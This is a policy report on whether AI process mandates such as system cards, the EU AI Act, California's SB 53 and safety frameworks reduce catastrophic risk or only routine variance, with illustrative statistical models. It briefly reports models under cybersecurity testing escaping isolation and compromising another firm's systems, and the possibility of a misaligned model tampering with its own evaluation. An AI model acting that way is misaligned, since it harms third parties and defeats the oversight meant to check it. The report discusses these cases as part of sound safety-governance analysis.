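# Whether standardizing AI development processes reduces tail risk or only routine variance

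## The question and its terms

Governments and standards bodies increasingly regulate how AI developers work. A developer may have to assess risks before a release, run tests, document the results, put the decision through a review and let outsiders audit it. Such a rule is a *process mandate*, a binding requirement to carry out and record certain steps, whatever result they produce. Lawmakers intend several of the newest mandates to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it is unclear whether they do. Set procedures might make rare disasters less likely, or they might mainly make ordinary quality more consistent across products. The same question has come up in software engineering, medical devices, chemical plants and offshore drilling, where the record is longer.

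### One release

In September 2026 Anthropic, a US developer, released one language model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The *System Card*, the safety document released with them, gives a fair picture of what such a procedure involves. The procedure starts from a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic has two frameworks, a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a compliance framework that covers its duties under Californian and EU rules.

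The company names its main hazards in advance. One is a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical degree make a known chemical or biological weapon. Another is a model that could do the work of the few specialists who can develop a new one. Two more concern autonomy: misaligned systems (ones pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes positions, and systems that automate research.

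Anthropic then ran tests on the model, some of them automatic, such as a check on whether it could design DNA fragments that slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. In a tabletop exercise, five biologists with doctorates spent 16 hours working on defences against engineered pathogens alongside experts in using language models. The aim was to see whether such teams could match world-leading specialists. External evaluators also ran assessments. Anthropic decided to treat the model as capable of helping with known weapons and applied the matching safeguards, but judged that it could not replace the rare specialists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, describes the sign-off in more detail. Specialist teams wrote a capability report, a separate internal team criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision.

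A standardized procedure could plausibly catch a *known failure mode*, a way of failing that its writers anticipated and wrote checks for. One example is a model that has become good at designing pathogens. Even these checks are rough. Two of the chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 judged it about as helpful as its predecessor and as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a score of zero.

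A *novel failure mode* is a way of failing that nobody wrote a check for. The procedure is less effective against these, though it helps somewhat. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic let its own staff and some consenting outside users work with the model, then reviewed what had happened. An open search like that can find faults nobody had thought to look for. But it can only find faults that occur during the trial, and one that appears once in ten million uses probably won't.

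### Tail risk and routine variance

*Tail risk* is the probability of rare failures that do far more harm than ordinary ones. *Routine variance* is the frequent, moderate spread in quality from one release, product or plant to the next. If L is the harm that one release does and t is a level of harm far above the ordinary, tail risk is P(L > t) and routine variance is Var(L | L ≤ t), the spread in harm among releases that don't exceed t.

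Tail risk and routine variance can change independently, and an example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that out of 1,000 releases, 200 have a moderate defect that does one unit of harm each, and one ends in a catastrophe that does 10,000 units. A new procedure halves the moderate defects but does nothing about the catastrophe. Anyone counting incidents sees a drop from 201 to 101 and will probably call the procedure a success, but total harm has fallen only from 10,200 units to 10,100, or about one per cent. A different procedure that halves the chance of the catastrophe and leaves the moderate defects alone would cut expected harm by almost half, yet the incident count would hardly change.

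When catastrophes are too rare to count, an analyst may count moderate defects instead. Moderate defects are then a *surrogate measure*, a frequent event used in place of the rare one of interest. Whether this is legitimate depends on whether moderate defects and catastrophes have common causes, which is much of what people disagree about.

### Frequency, severity and foresight

People arguing about procedures often conflate how frequently a failure happens, how much harm it does and whether anyone foresaw that kind of failure. A rare failure can easily be one that does little harm and that people foresaw.

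A hazard can be severe and still be familiar. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, gives an example. OpenAI's safety framework had defined a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which a suitably equipped model can discover unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction. The company suspected that its model Astra might reach that level, ran further evaluations, concluded that it had, and called for stronger safeguards. This hazard is among the worst in computing, and the procedure caught it because the framework had already defined it.

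Conversely, a surprise can be harmless. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tended to switch language unexpectedly. It seems unlikely that a regulator would list this as a hazard or that it would cause much harm.

Rarity and novelty tend to go together, which may be why people confuse them. A fault that occurs every week soon gets its own check and stops being novel. One that occurs every thirty years may get a check only after a disaster, or never. Some failures are also new combinations of familiar parts. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, takes this idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In his account of "normal accidents", small failures happen all the time in any complex system, and safety devices and experienced staff cope with them. Occasionally two or more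 combine in an unexpected way and defeat the safeguards. If the parts of the system are tightly coupled, the trouble then spreads faster than anyone can respond.

Some developers now make separate arguments about known and unknown faults. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and separately that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. No test for a named fault can establish the second claim. Anthropic relies instead on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and a broad assessment of their behaviour. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

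### Three hypotheses

The *broad-benefit* hypothesis is that procedures reduce both ordinary and catastrophic failures. If disasters occur when small faults coincide, then reducing small faults also makes disasters less likely. A firm that has to search for its own hazards may also find some that no regulator knew about. Much safety regulation rests on this idea. The Transportation Research Board committee wrote that rules requiring safety management systems "presume" that steady attention to organisational dynamics and emerging risks should lower the probability of catastrophe, even if nobody can demonstrate the reduction empirically.

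On the *routine-only* hypothesis, procedures reduce ordinary failures but not tail risk, because people write checks for failures they have seen or imagined and improve those checks on failures that recur. Failures that no one anticipated get through. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) comes close to this view in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November successors to the models above. He agreed that the new model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, and he thought the company's process led to good decisions most of the time. He was not convinced that it would catch a sudden step change in advance. A process that judged every incremental release correctly but missed the one discontinuous release would also lead to good decisions most of the time.

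Checks can also become less useful as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on one of Anthropic's standard cybersecurity tests, and the company concluded that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, called releasing the model the correct decision, even though he described the process behind it as "breaking down".

The *backfire* hypothesis grants the gains on ordinary failures and adds side effects that push the other way:

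- Complacency. People who have passed every check may stop worrying. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, critics blamed the earlier rules for a "compliance mind-set", in which operators concentrated on a checklist of narrow duties.
- Diverted effort. Hours that go into the required tests and paperwork are hours in which nobody is looking for hazards off the list. Hurry makes this worse. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that was testing it, under time pressure, and the company acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle tamper with its own examination this way. It did not think the risk significant in that case.
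- Uniformity. When everyone uses the same checks, everyone misses the same things.

Accidents can even happen during the checks themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards got past their isolation and compromised another company's systems.

Backfire can include cases where the side effects of the checks only cancel their gains, leaving the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The observable result would match the routine-only hypothesis, but the remedy would differ, since adding more checks of the same sort would add more of the same side effects.

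All three could be true of different hazards at the same firm. The claim that standardization has a broad benefit is most plausible for known catastrophes with tests that measure something close to them. For novel failures, the claim also assumes that general diligence carries over. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much of the tail consists of known hazards, and nobody has a trustworthy estimate of that for AI.

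### Four types of rule

"Procedure" covers rules that work quite differently. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the same 2018 National Academies study, sorts them by two distinctions. A rule can command a means (take this action) or an end (reach or avoid this result). It can also target one contributor to a problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). Together, these distinctions give four types, shown here with an AI example of each.

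| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days | Keep a model's score on a particular dangerous-capability test below a fixed value |
| **Macro** | Write and publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | Pay damages if a model causes serious harm |

Both examples in the means column come from SB 53, a 2025 California law on the largest AI developers. Anthropic listed the 15-day deadline among the law's duties when it endorsed the bill, and the framework requirement made mandatory what Anthropic and other developers had been doing voluntarily. The clearest analogue to a micro-ends rule is a threshold Anthropic used internally when it tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It counted any score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and the model scored 0.802 and 0.872. A law that forbade release above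 0.80 would be a micro-ends rule, but Anthropic used its threshold only as one input to a wider judgement. Liability is the standard macro-ends case, and an Anthropic proposal for federal testing rules would preserve common-law claims.

The boundaries are somewhat blurry. The National Academies committee classed disclosure duties as micro-means when they are meant to inform the reader, and as macro-means when they are meant to make the firm notice its own contribution to the problem. Incident reporting could be either, depending on its purpose.

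Everyday labels add to the confusion. The US pipeline regulator calls its risk-management requirements "performance-based", although they prescribe a way of managing and no level of performance. Two plainer terms avoid this. A *management-based rule*, the macro-means type, requires a firm to find its own hazards and plan controls for them, but does not name the controls. An *outcome-based rule*, which belongs in the ends column, requires the product to reach a stated result, such as a maximum failure rate.

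Each type has a different weakness in preventing catastrophes. Micro-means rules are clear and easy to police, but they require a regulator who already knows which actions matter. Micro-ends rules target results closer to the harm and let firms choose their methods, but they require someone to measure those results reliably. Liability targets the harm itself, but firms may discount it because they don't expect an accident or because bankruptcy caps what they would pay. The committee considered liability unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

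That leaves management-based rules, which regulators favour where dangers are complex and particular to each site. They are the only type of process mandate that is supposed to reach hazards the regulator doesn't know about. In The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, Cary Coglianese, a member of the committee, and Thomas Menzies, its study director, write that the regulator must be able to audit and inspect what firms do, and that firms must be competent to analyse their own risks. Without both, they warn, these rules will be less effective than their designers want.

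### One firm or a whole industry

Standardizing can mean that one firm treats all its products alike, or that all firms do the same thing. Anthropic does the first when it reuses tests. It ran the same three automated tests for known biological weapons on Claude Opus 5 as on earlier models, with almost no changes, so it can compare their scores. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47. But reusing the tests also repeats any gaps in them on every release.

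The same defect has wider effects across an industry. A *shared blind spot* is a flaw that several checks, or several firms using the same checks, all miss for the same reason. If ten developers each invented their own tests, one might well catch a dangerous capability that another missed. That second chance disappears if they all use the same test. But a common standard can also raise the weakest developer's practices, which may matter more than diversity among the careful developers if the catastrophe would start with the weakest one.

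A management-based rule in principle standardizes the duty to have a plan and lets each firm decide what the plan contains. The plans may still converge in practice. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and these frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Whether firms share blind spots depends more on how much their tests overlap than on how similar their documents look.

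### The kinds of evidence

No experiment has randomly assigned AI developers to different procedures and compared how often catastrophes followed, so all the evidence is indirect. This report begins with the rules now in force and their supporters' case for them. Formal models can show which hypothesis follows from which assumptions, but not which assumptions hold. The statistics of rare events explain why a long run without disaster is only weak evidence of safety.

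The field records begin with software organisations. Assessors give each one a *process maturity level* from 1 to 5 under the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), based on how defined and measured its procedures are, and the outcomes recorded are mostly ordinary bugs. The medical device data come closer to measuring serious harm. US law requires *design controls*, meaning planning, review, verification, validation and record-keeping while a device is being designed, and the Food and Drug Administration reserves the *Class I recall* for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Accident records from chemical plants and other regulated industries come next, followed by investigations of disasters at organisations whose safety procedures were well established. These investigations examine tail events directly, but only at organisations where one has already happened.

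AI differs from all of these industries in that new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk modeled on those in other safety-critical industries, acknowledges that this makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. The failures at AI developers in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence that doesn't have to be carried over from another industry, but their record is the shortest.

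## What AI rules require of developers, and the case for process rules

In December 2026, the main rules for AI developers are process mandates or voluntary versions of them, apart from a few outright bans such as the EU's ban on social scoring by governments. The process rules have four kinds of requirements: keeping records, running tests specified in advance, searching for unforeseen hazards, and stopping or delaying when something bad turns up. Only some of these duties could reveal a novel failure mode, so the mix matters for tail risk.

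*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, nearly double the number from the year before. Almost 150 of them became law. The media call all of it "AI legislation", although a deepfake law and a law on rogue AI systems address quite different harms. Far fewer measures cover a developer's whole procedure or aim at catastrophes.

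### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act sets detailed process requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification and many AI components of products already covered by EU safety law. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to run risk management as a continuous cycle throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against the risks it identified. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The European Commission's *Article 9* page has the text as amended in July 2026.

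Almost all of this concerns known failure modes, since a metric fixed beforehand measures something its author already thought of. The exception is a duty to evaluate "other risks" that show up in monitoring data once the system is in use. That could catch a novel fault that causes small problems before a large one, but it comes too late if the first sign is a catastrophe. The article also leaves out any risk that the provider can't reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

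Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system, documented in written policies, procedures and instructions. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists 13 required parts, none of which separately specifies when a provider should stop. By a rough count, one part is mainly about testing, and two (the Article 9 system and monitoring after release) could turn up something new. The other ten are mostly procedures, records and lines of responsibility, such as a compliance strategy, data management and communication with authorities.

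Neither article binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed both to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators said that delays to technical standards and national supervision arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, announced one of the awaited standards, for Article 17, on 24 July, the day the postponement appeared in the EU's official journal. Systems already on the market when the duties start will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 9 therefore can't yet provide any evidence on failure rates,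 ordinary or catastrophic.

### The EU code for the most advanced models

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers can meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter matters only to the few companies that make such models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

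Much of the chapter concerns records. A developer has to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents. It has two days to report an incident if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days if the model seriously harmed someone's health. In the model report, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that outsiders can interpret the results for themselves.

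The code goes further than Article 9 in requiring developers to look for surprises. Besides testing for each identified risk, they must do open-ended testing aimed at "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". A developer that evaluates a model before release without outsiders must justify doing so. After release, developers must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate when evaluators publish. Outsiders don't necessarily share the developer's assumptions, so outside evaluation also helps protect against shared blind spots.

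Developers do not have to open a model to outside evaluators for a given risk if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This exception saves effort on minor updates, where repeating the evaluations would probably find little. But it also reduces scrutiny whenever the developer believes that nothing important has changed, and that belief would be wrong if the model's capabilities had jumped unnoticed.

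The code also contains a stopping rule. A developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that repeats until every identified risk reaches an acceptable level. The developer writes the criteria, but it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the current model has not reached, and leave a safety margin in case tests understate what the model can do or safeguards fail.

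Together, these duties could allow a novel failure mode to stop a release. Open-ended testing would turn up something odd, the developer would add it to the list of risks, and the risk would then have to pass the acceptance test. Each step depends on the developer's judgement.

### California, New York, Washington and ISO

California's SB 53 followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out research-based principles that state officials could use to write laws for the most advanced models. The law requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. So even a law written specifically about tail events covers only foreseeable ones. Each developer's framework determines what it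 tests and when it stops. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might use.

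Three bills in Congress, none of which is law, would go beyond this. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 comparison in the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions affect third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

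ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work through policies, risk assessments, internal audits and regular review. Adoption is voluntary. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that this and related standards mainly address narrow AI, systems built for a particular task. Most of the standard was written before general-purpose models became prominent. The safety practices that developers of advanced AI have since adopted don't fully match established risk management and may undermine it.

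| Instrument | Records | Named tests | Search for the unforeseen | Stop or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 17 (from December 2027) | Written policies, procedures and files | Preset metrics and thresholds | Monitoring data after release | Remaining risk must be acceptable |
| EU code of practice | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Tests for each identified risk | Open-ended testing, outside evaluators | Developer may proceed only if it judges risk acceptable |
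| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports | Those in the developer's framework | Little beyond the framework | As the framework commits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documented management system | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice |
| White House accord | Outside audits | Depends on the January standards | Safety teams might do it | Depends on the January standards |
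| Bills in Congress | Varies | Government evaluations | Resident evaluators (SAFE AI Act) | Government could block a model |

Existing AI rules mostly require record-keeping, partly because an inspector can check whether a report exists and covers the required headings much more easily than whether somebody searched hard for an unknown danger. Even for the other duties, regulators mostly receive documents. A developer that assigned bored staff to 40 hours of open-ended testing could produce the same paperwork as one that assigned its best people.

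Only the search duties are directed at novel failure modes, and they take up the least space. Stopping duties depend on someone having found a problem, though staged release is a partial exception. If a developer releases a model slowly, to few users at first, a fault that nobody foresaw may appear while the harm is still small. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes staged releases with monitoring for cases where nobody knows the right safety threshold. Nobody has to imagine the fault beforehand, but it has to appear early and still be containable when it does.

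### The argument for making firms look

The obvious alternative to management-based rules is fixed rules that specify what firms must build or what score they must reach. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who served on the National Academies committee, and the computer scientist Colton Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that fixed rules don't suit AI.

Coglianese and Crum argue that a regulator who prescribes a design or a safety test is generalising about a class of products, which works if the class is fairly stable and causes a known set of problems for reasons people understand. AI systems differ in architecture, training data and training settings. A general-purpose model also has more uses than any regulator could list, and both models and uses keep changing. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate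 from zip codes that correlate with race, and the ban may hinder a developer who is trying to detect this.

They would make the developer responsible for looking for risks, because it usually knows more about its system than the regulator does. Its plan might have to include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Regulators or outside auditors would examine the plan and the records. The "leash" in the title stands for flexible regulation that still needs this oversight.

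They accept fixed rules in some cases. A regulation could require a chatbot to give the number of a crisis hotline when a user asks how to harm themselves, and an AI-assisted car brake can take the same test as any other brake. They would also set stricter requirements for systems with a bad record or a large potential for harm, up to having the regulator approve the firm's management plan.

This is a convincing argument against relying on fixed prescriptions for general-purpose models, but it is incomplete as an argument about tail risk. It shows that the developer is better placed than the regulator to look for dangers, not how often the developer will find one that has never caused harm. Coglianese and Crum cite declines in toxic pollution and foodborne illness under similar rules elsewhere, but those are mostly frequent harms with familiar causes. Their main AI examples are a fatal road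 accident, a teenager's suicide and discriminatory software, which are serious but not single events on the scale SB 53 addresses.

The road accident illustrates the difficulty. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't determine what she was or whether their paths would meet. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more night-time testing. They may be right, but a pedestrian in the dark is a very well-known hazard, so the example is little evidence that review would catch novel ones. The car also had a human supervisor on board, who was allegedly watching television on her phone, and her presence didn't prevent the crash.

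Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" and write their plans as a formality, so they want some form of auditing. But an auditor who works from the developer's own list of hazards will mostly confirm that the developer dealt with those hazards.

### Too broad and too narrow

One objection to process rules is that they burden developers whose products are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Another is that, for developers whose products could cause one, the rules address only the hazards that somebody foresaw.

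Some of the EU's rules are too broad. Its systemic-risk duties are presumed to apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that covered a handful of models when the Act passed. In the statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the code's chairs cite estimates that it will cover hundreds within a few years, and they urge the Commission to change it. Covering so many models could affect tail risk as well as cost, because a small regulator with hundreds of reports to read has less time for the ones that matter. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there was responsible for monitoring developments at the frontier.

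Breadth also weakens general standards. An error rate that would be fine in content moderation might be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so, as Bisconti and Galisai explain, a standard for all AI can prescribe methods and evidence but can't set meaningful performance thresholds. They want specialised standards to set those thresholds for each sector. Until those standards exist, a company can follow the general method conscientiously without any outside limit on how often its system may fail.

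The more serious objection is that the rules are too narrow. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation assumes people in the regulated firm can predict and control the risks of what they do, and that AI agents undermine this assumption. A user gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent chooses how to pursue it. It may bring in other AI systems, make payments or act on outside services, and its behaviour can drift over many interactions.

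Knowledge is also split along the supply chain. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how customers will use it, and customers may never learn of those limitations. Some hazards come from combining parts from different firms and appear only once the system is running. This is close to Perrow's account of normal accidents, except that no single company can see all the parts. Reed and colleagues think it may become increasingly unworkable to hold firms responsible on the basis that humans can foresee risks.

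Coglianese and Crum have a fair answer on breadth. They would reserve the leash for systems that could do significant harm and vary its strength, and a regulator can fix a bad threshold. Their best reply on narrowness is that fixed rules do even worse against novel failure modes, because they depend on what the regulator already knows. Liability doesn't depend on the regulator's foresight, although courts often ask what the defendant could have foreseen. A cap on how fast capabilities grow, as in the SAFE AI Act, could also work without a list of dangers, though it would slow harmless progress too.

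A duty to search can work better than a fixed rule and still find very little. How much it finds depends heavily on how the duty is written. Article 9 ties identification before release to known and foreseeable risks, so the objection applies to it directly. The code's open-ended testing and outside access at least let a developer find something it had no hypothesis about. Even Bisconti and Galisai, who want firms to analyse risk scenarios for new models, would build the scenarios from known classes of failure and update the collection periodically. That is a sensible way to keep up with hazards that have begun to appear, but it offers little protection against hazards that have not yet appeared.

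### What documentation does

Because present rules mostly require record-keeping, the case for them depends partly on what records accomplish. Ziosi and colleagues reserve "mitigation" for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, and they treat recording and reporting as separate activities that accompany risk management. By that division, documentation can reduce risk only indirectly, if someone reads it and acts on it or if having to write it changes what the developer does.

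A developer who must state the conditions under which its safety argument would fail has to think about them, and its critics can check them later. Records also make it possible to investigate incidents. Bisconti and Galisai note that AI incidents and near misses often become visible only when someone analyses the logs. The EU code requires developers to collect information in advance because it may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. For an agent that can act through outside tools, the log may be the only way to find out which action went wrong.

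These benefits bear more on routine variance than on tail risk. Bisconti and Galisai say the detailed testing and reporting requirements they propose help people compare systems, detect when a new version is worse and hold providers to their claims, but will not "solve AI safety in the abstract". Companies make quality more consistent by comparing versions and catching deterioration. Documentation could prevent a catastrophe mainly by recording near misses, provided the disaster has smaller forerunners and someone is reading the logs. Without such forerunners, the records will help explain the disaster afterwards, which could still prevent a second one.

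Under the code, the AI Office receives the model report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim one. Preparing the report may discipline the developer's decisions, but the regulator has little opportunity to object before release. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would make the same kind of document much more consequential.

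Companies can also come to treat documentation as the goal. In the EU, a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Bisconti and Galisai defend this presumption because without it, every company would invent its own proof of safety and assessors would have to judge each one from scratch. That is a good reason, but the presumption also rewards a company more for producing the listed evidence than for investigating anything not on the list. The listed evidence is also often thin. Ziosi and colleagues report uneven adoption of model cards and system cards, the summaries in which developers describe a model's uses and limits, and find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

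### What experts expected

Researchers lack outcome data, so they have asked experts. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a study by the research institute RAND in which 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures. These measures might lead developers to reduce the chance of catastrophic harms, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control. The study used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views in between. This panel completed three rounds in January and February 2025.

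The panel rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising categories, and mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. But the experts were uncertain about both the desirability and the feasibility of most categories, and by the last round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them.

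The results of an earlier, larger survey seem far more hopeful. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts assessed 27 measures that developers could take. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, and 70% to 86% agreed that risk assessments before release would be. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible.

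The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 2024 survey asked whether a measure would work if developers carried it out, whereas the RAND panel judged whether legal and policy measures were desirable and feasible. An expert could believe that good audits catch dangerous models and still expect Congress not to require them, or expect mandatory audits to become a formality. RAND's low rating for mandatory audits is therefore weak evidence that audits don't reduce tail risk. The other survey's high ratings are weak evidence that they do, because the experts were predicting the effects of measures that few developers had used for long. The RAND panel also answered before California passed SB 53 and before the EU published its final code.

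Both groups favoured disclosure. Incident reporting and the sharing of security information had the most support in the 2024 survey, with 70% to 91% agreement. Romanosky and colleagues recommend structured disclosure programmes together with legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action for probing AI systems. Incident reports can turn one company's near miss into a known failure mode for the rest. Safe harbours encourage outside researchers to look for problems without being limited to the developer's list of hazards.

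## Models of how standard procedures affect rare failures

How people expect a safety procedure to affect catastrophes depends largely on what they think causes them. Five small models show how much the expected effect changes when one assumption changes. Their numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI.

### Catastrophe as an extreme case of ordinary failure

Suppose each release has a severity score for how badly it goes wrong, and the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If a release counts as catastrophic when its score is more than 4 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average, about 3.2 releases in 100,000 will be catastrophic.

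Now a new procedure makes releases more alike and cuts the standard deviation by 20%. The threshold for catastrophe stays the same, but it is now 4/0.8 = 5 standard deviations from the average. The probability of exceeding it is 2.9 in 10 million, about 110 times lower than before. The reduction is larger for thresholds further from the average. If the threshold had originally been at 3 standard deviations, the same procedure would make catastrophe about 15 times rarer, and at 5, about 1,400 times rarer. In this model, a modest gain in consistency reduces the rarest failures the most proportionally, and the broad-benefit hypothesis is right by a wide margin.

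A normal distribution tends to arise when a result is the sum of many small, independent influences, such as a tired tester, a vague instruction or a late change to the code. In this model, a catastrophe is a release in which unusually many of these influences went wrong together, so anything that shrinks the typical influence makes a catastrophe less likely. The model doesn't fit Perrow's tightly coupled systems well, because one fault in such a system can make the next one worse instead of just adding to it.

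The gain also depends on the average staying the same. If the procedure raised average severity by 0.8 of an original standard deviation, perhaps because staff stopped thinking for themselves, the threshold would again be (4 − 0.8)/0.8 = 4 standard deviations above the new average, and the gain would disappear.

### A second source of catastrophe

Another model keeps everything in the first and adds a novel failure mode that causes a catastrophe in 1 release in 10,000. The procedure has no check for this failure mode and doesn't affect it, so the total probability of catastrophe falls by 24%, from about 1.32 to about 1.00 in 10,000. The procedure works as well as in the first model on the failures it was written for, but those accounted for only about a quarter of the original risk.

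The probability of failure from the second, novel source therefore matters far more than the quality of the procedure. If that probability is 1 in a million, the same procedure lowers total risk by 96%. The reduction is 75% at 1 in 100,000 and 3% at 1 in 1,000.

Quality engineers make a related distinction between common and special causes of variation. Walter Shewhart, who developed statistical quality control in the 1920s, made the distinction under other names, and W. Edwards Deming later popularised the current terms. Common causes are the many small influences always present in a process. Special causes are events outside the usual pattern, such as a broken tool or a contaminated batch. A manager has to change the process itself to reduce common-cause variation, but dealing with a special cause requires finding what specifically went wrong. The first source in this model is common-cause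 variation and the second is a special cause.

Shewhart's control chart flags results that are too far from the average to be ordinary noise, so that engineers can look for a special cause. This works well in a factory, where the first bad batch costs some money and investigating it prevents many more. But like the AI Act's monitoring after release, a control chart can't prevent a catastrophe that is itself the first sign of a problem.

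Under the backfire hypothesis, diverted effort or complacency would raise the second source. An increase of about 31% would cancel the entire gain on the first.

### Heavy tails

The third model assumes that harm follows a power law with exponent 2, whose tail thins out far more slowly than that of a normal distribution. The probability of harm greater than x is (s/x)², where s is a scale that sets how large harms generally are. A procedure that cuts s by 20% multiplies the probability of exceeding any given level of harm by 0.8² = 0.64. Catastrophes therefore become 36% less likely, which is a worthwhile reduction but far smaller than a factor of 110.

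With a power law, the improvement is the same at every level of harm, so moderate incidents are a good surrogate measure. Neither of the other two models has this property. The table compares all three models. In the first two, anything beyond 2 of the original standard deviations counts as at least a moderate incident.

| Model | Fall in moderate or worse incidents | Fall in catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
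| Normal distribution | 73% | 99% |
| Normal distribution plus a novel source | 72% | 24% |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 36% | 36% |

As in the earlier example of 1,000 releases, the first two models predict nearly the same incident count, because a source that causes an incident once in 10,000 releases adds very little to the total.

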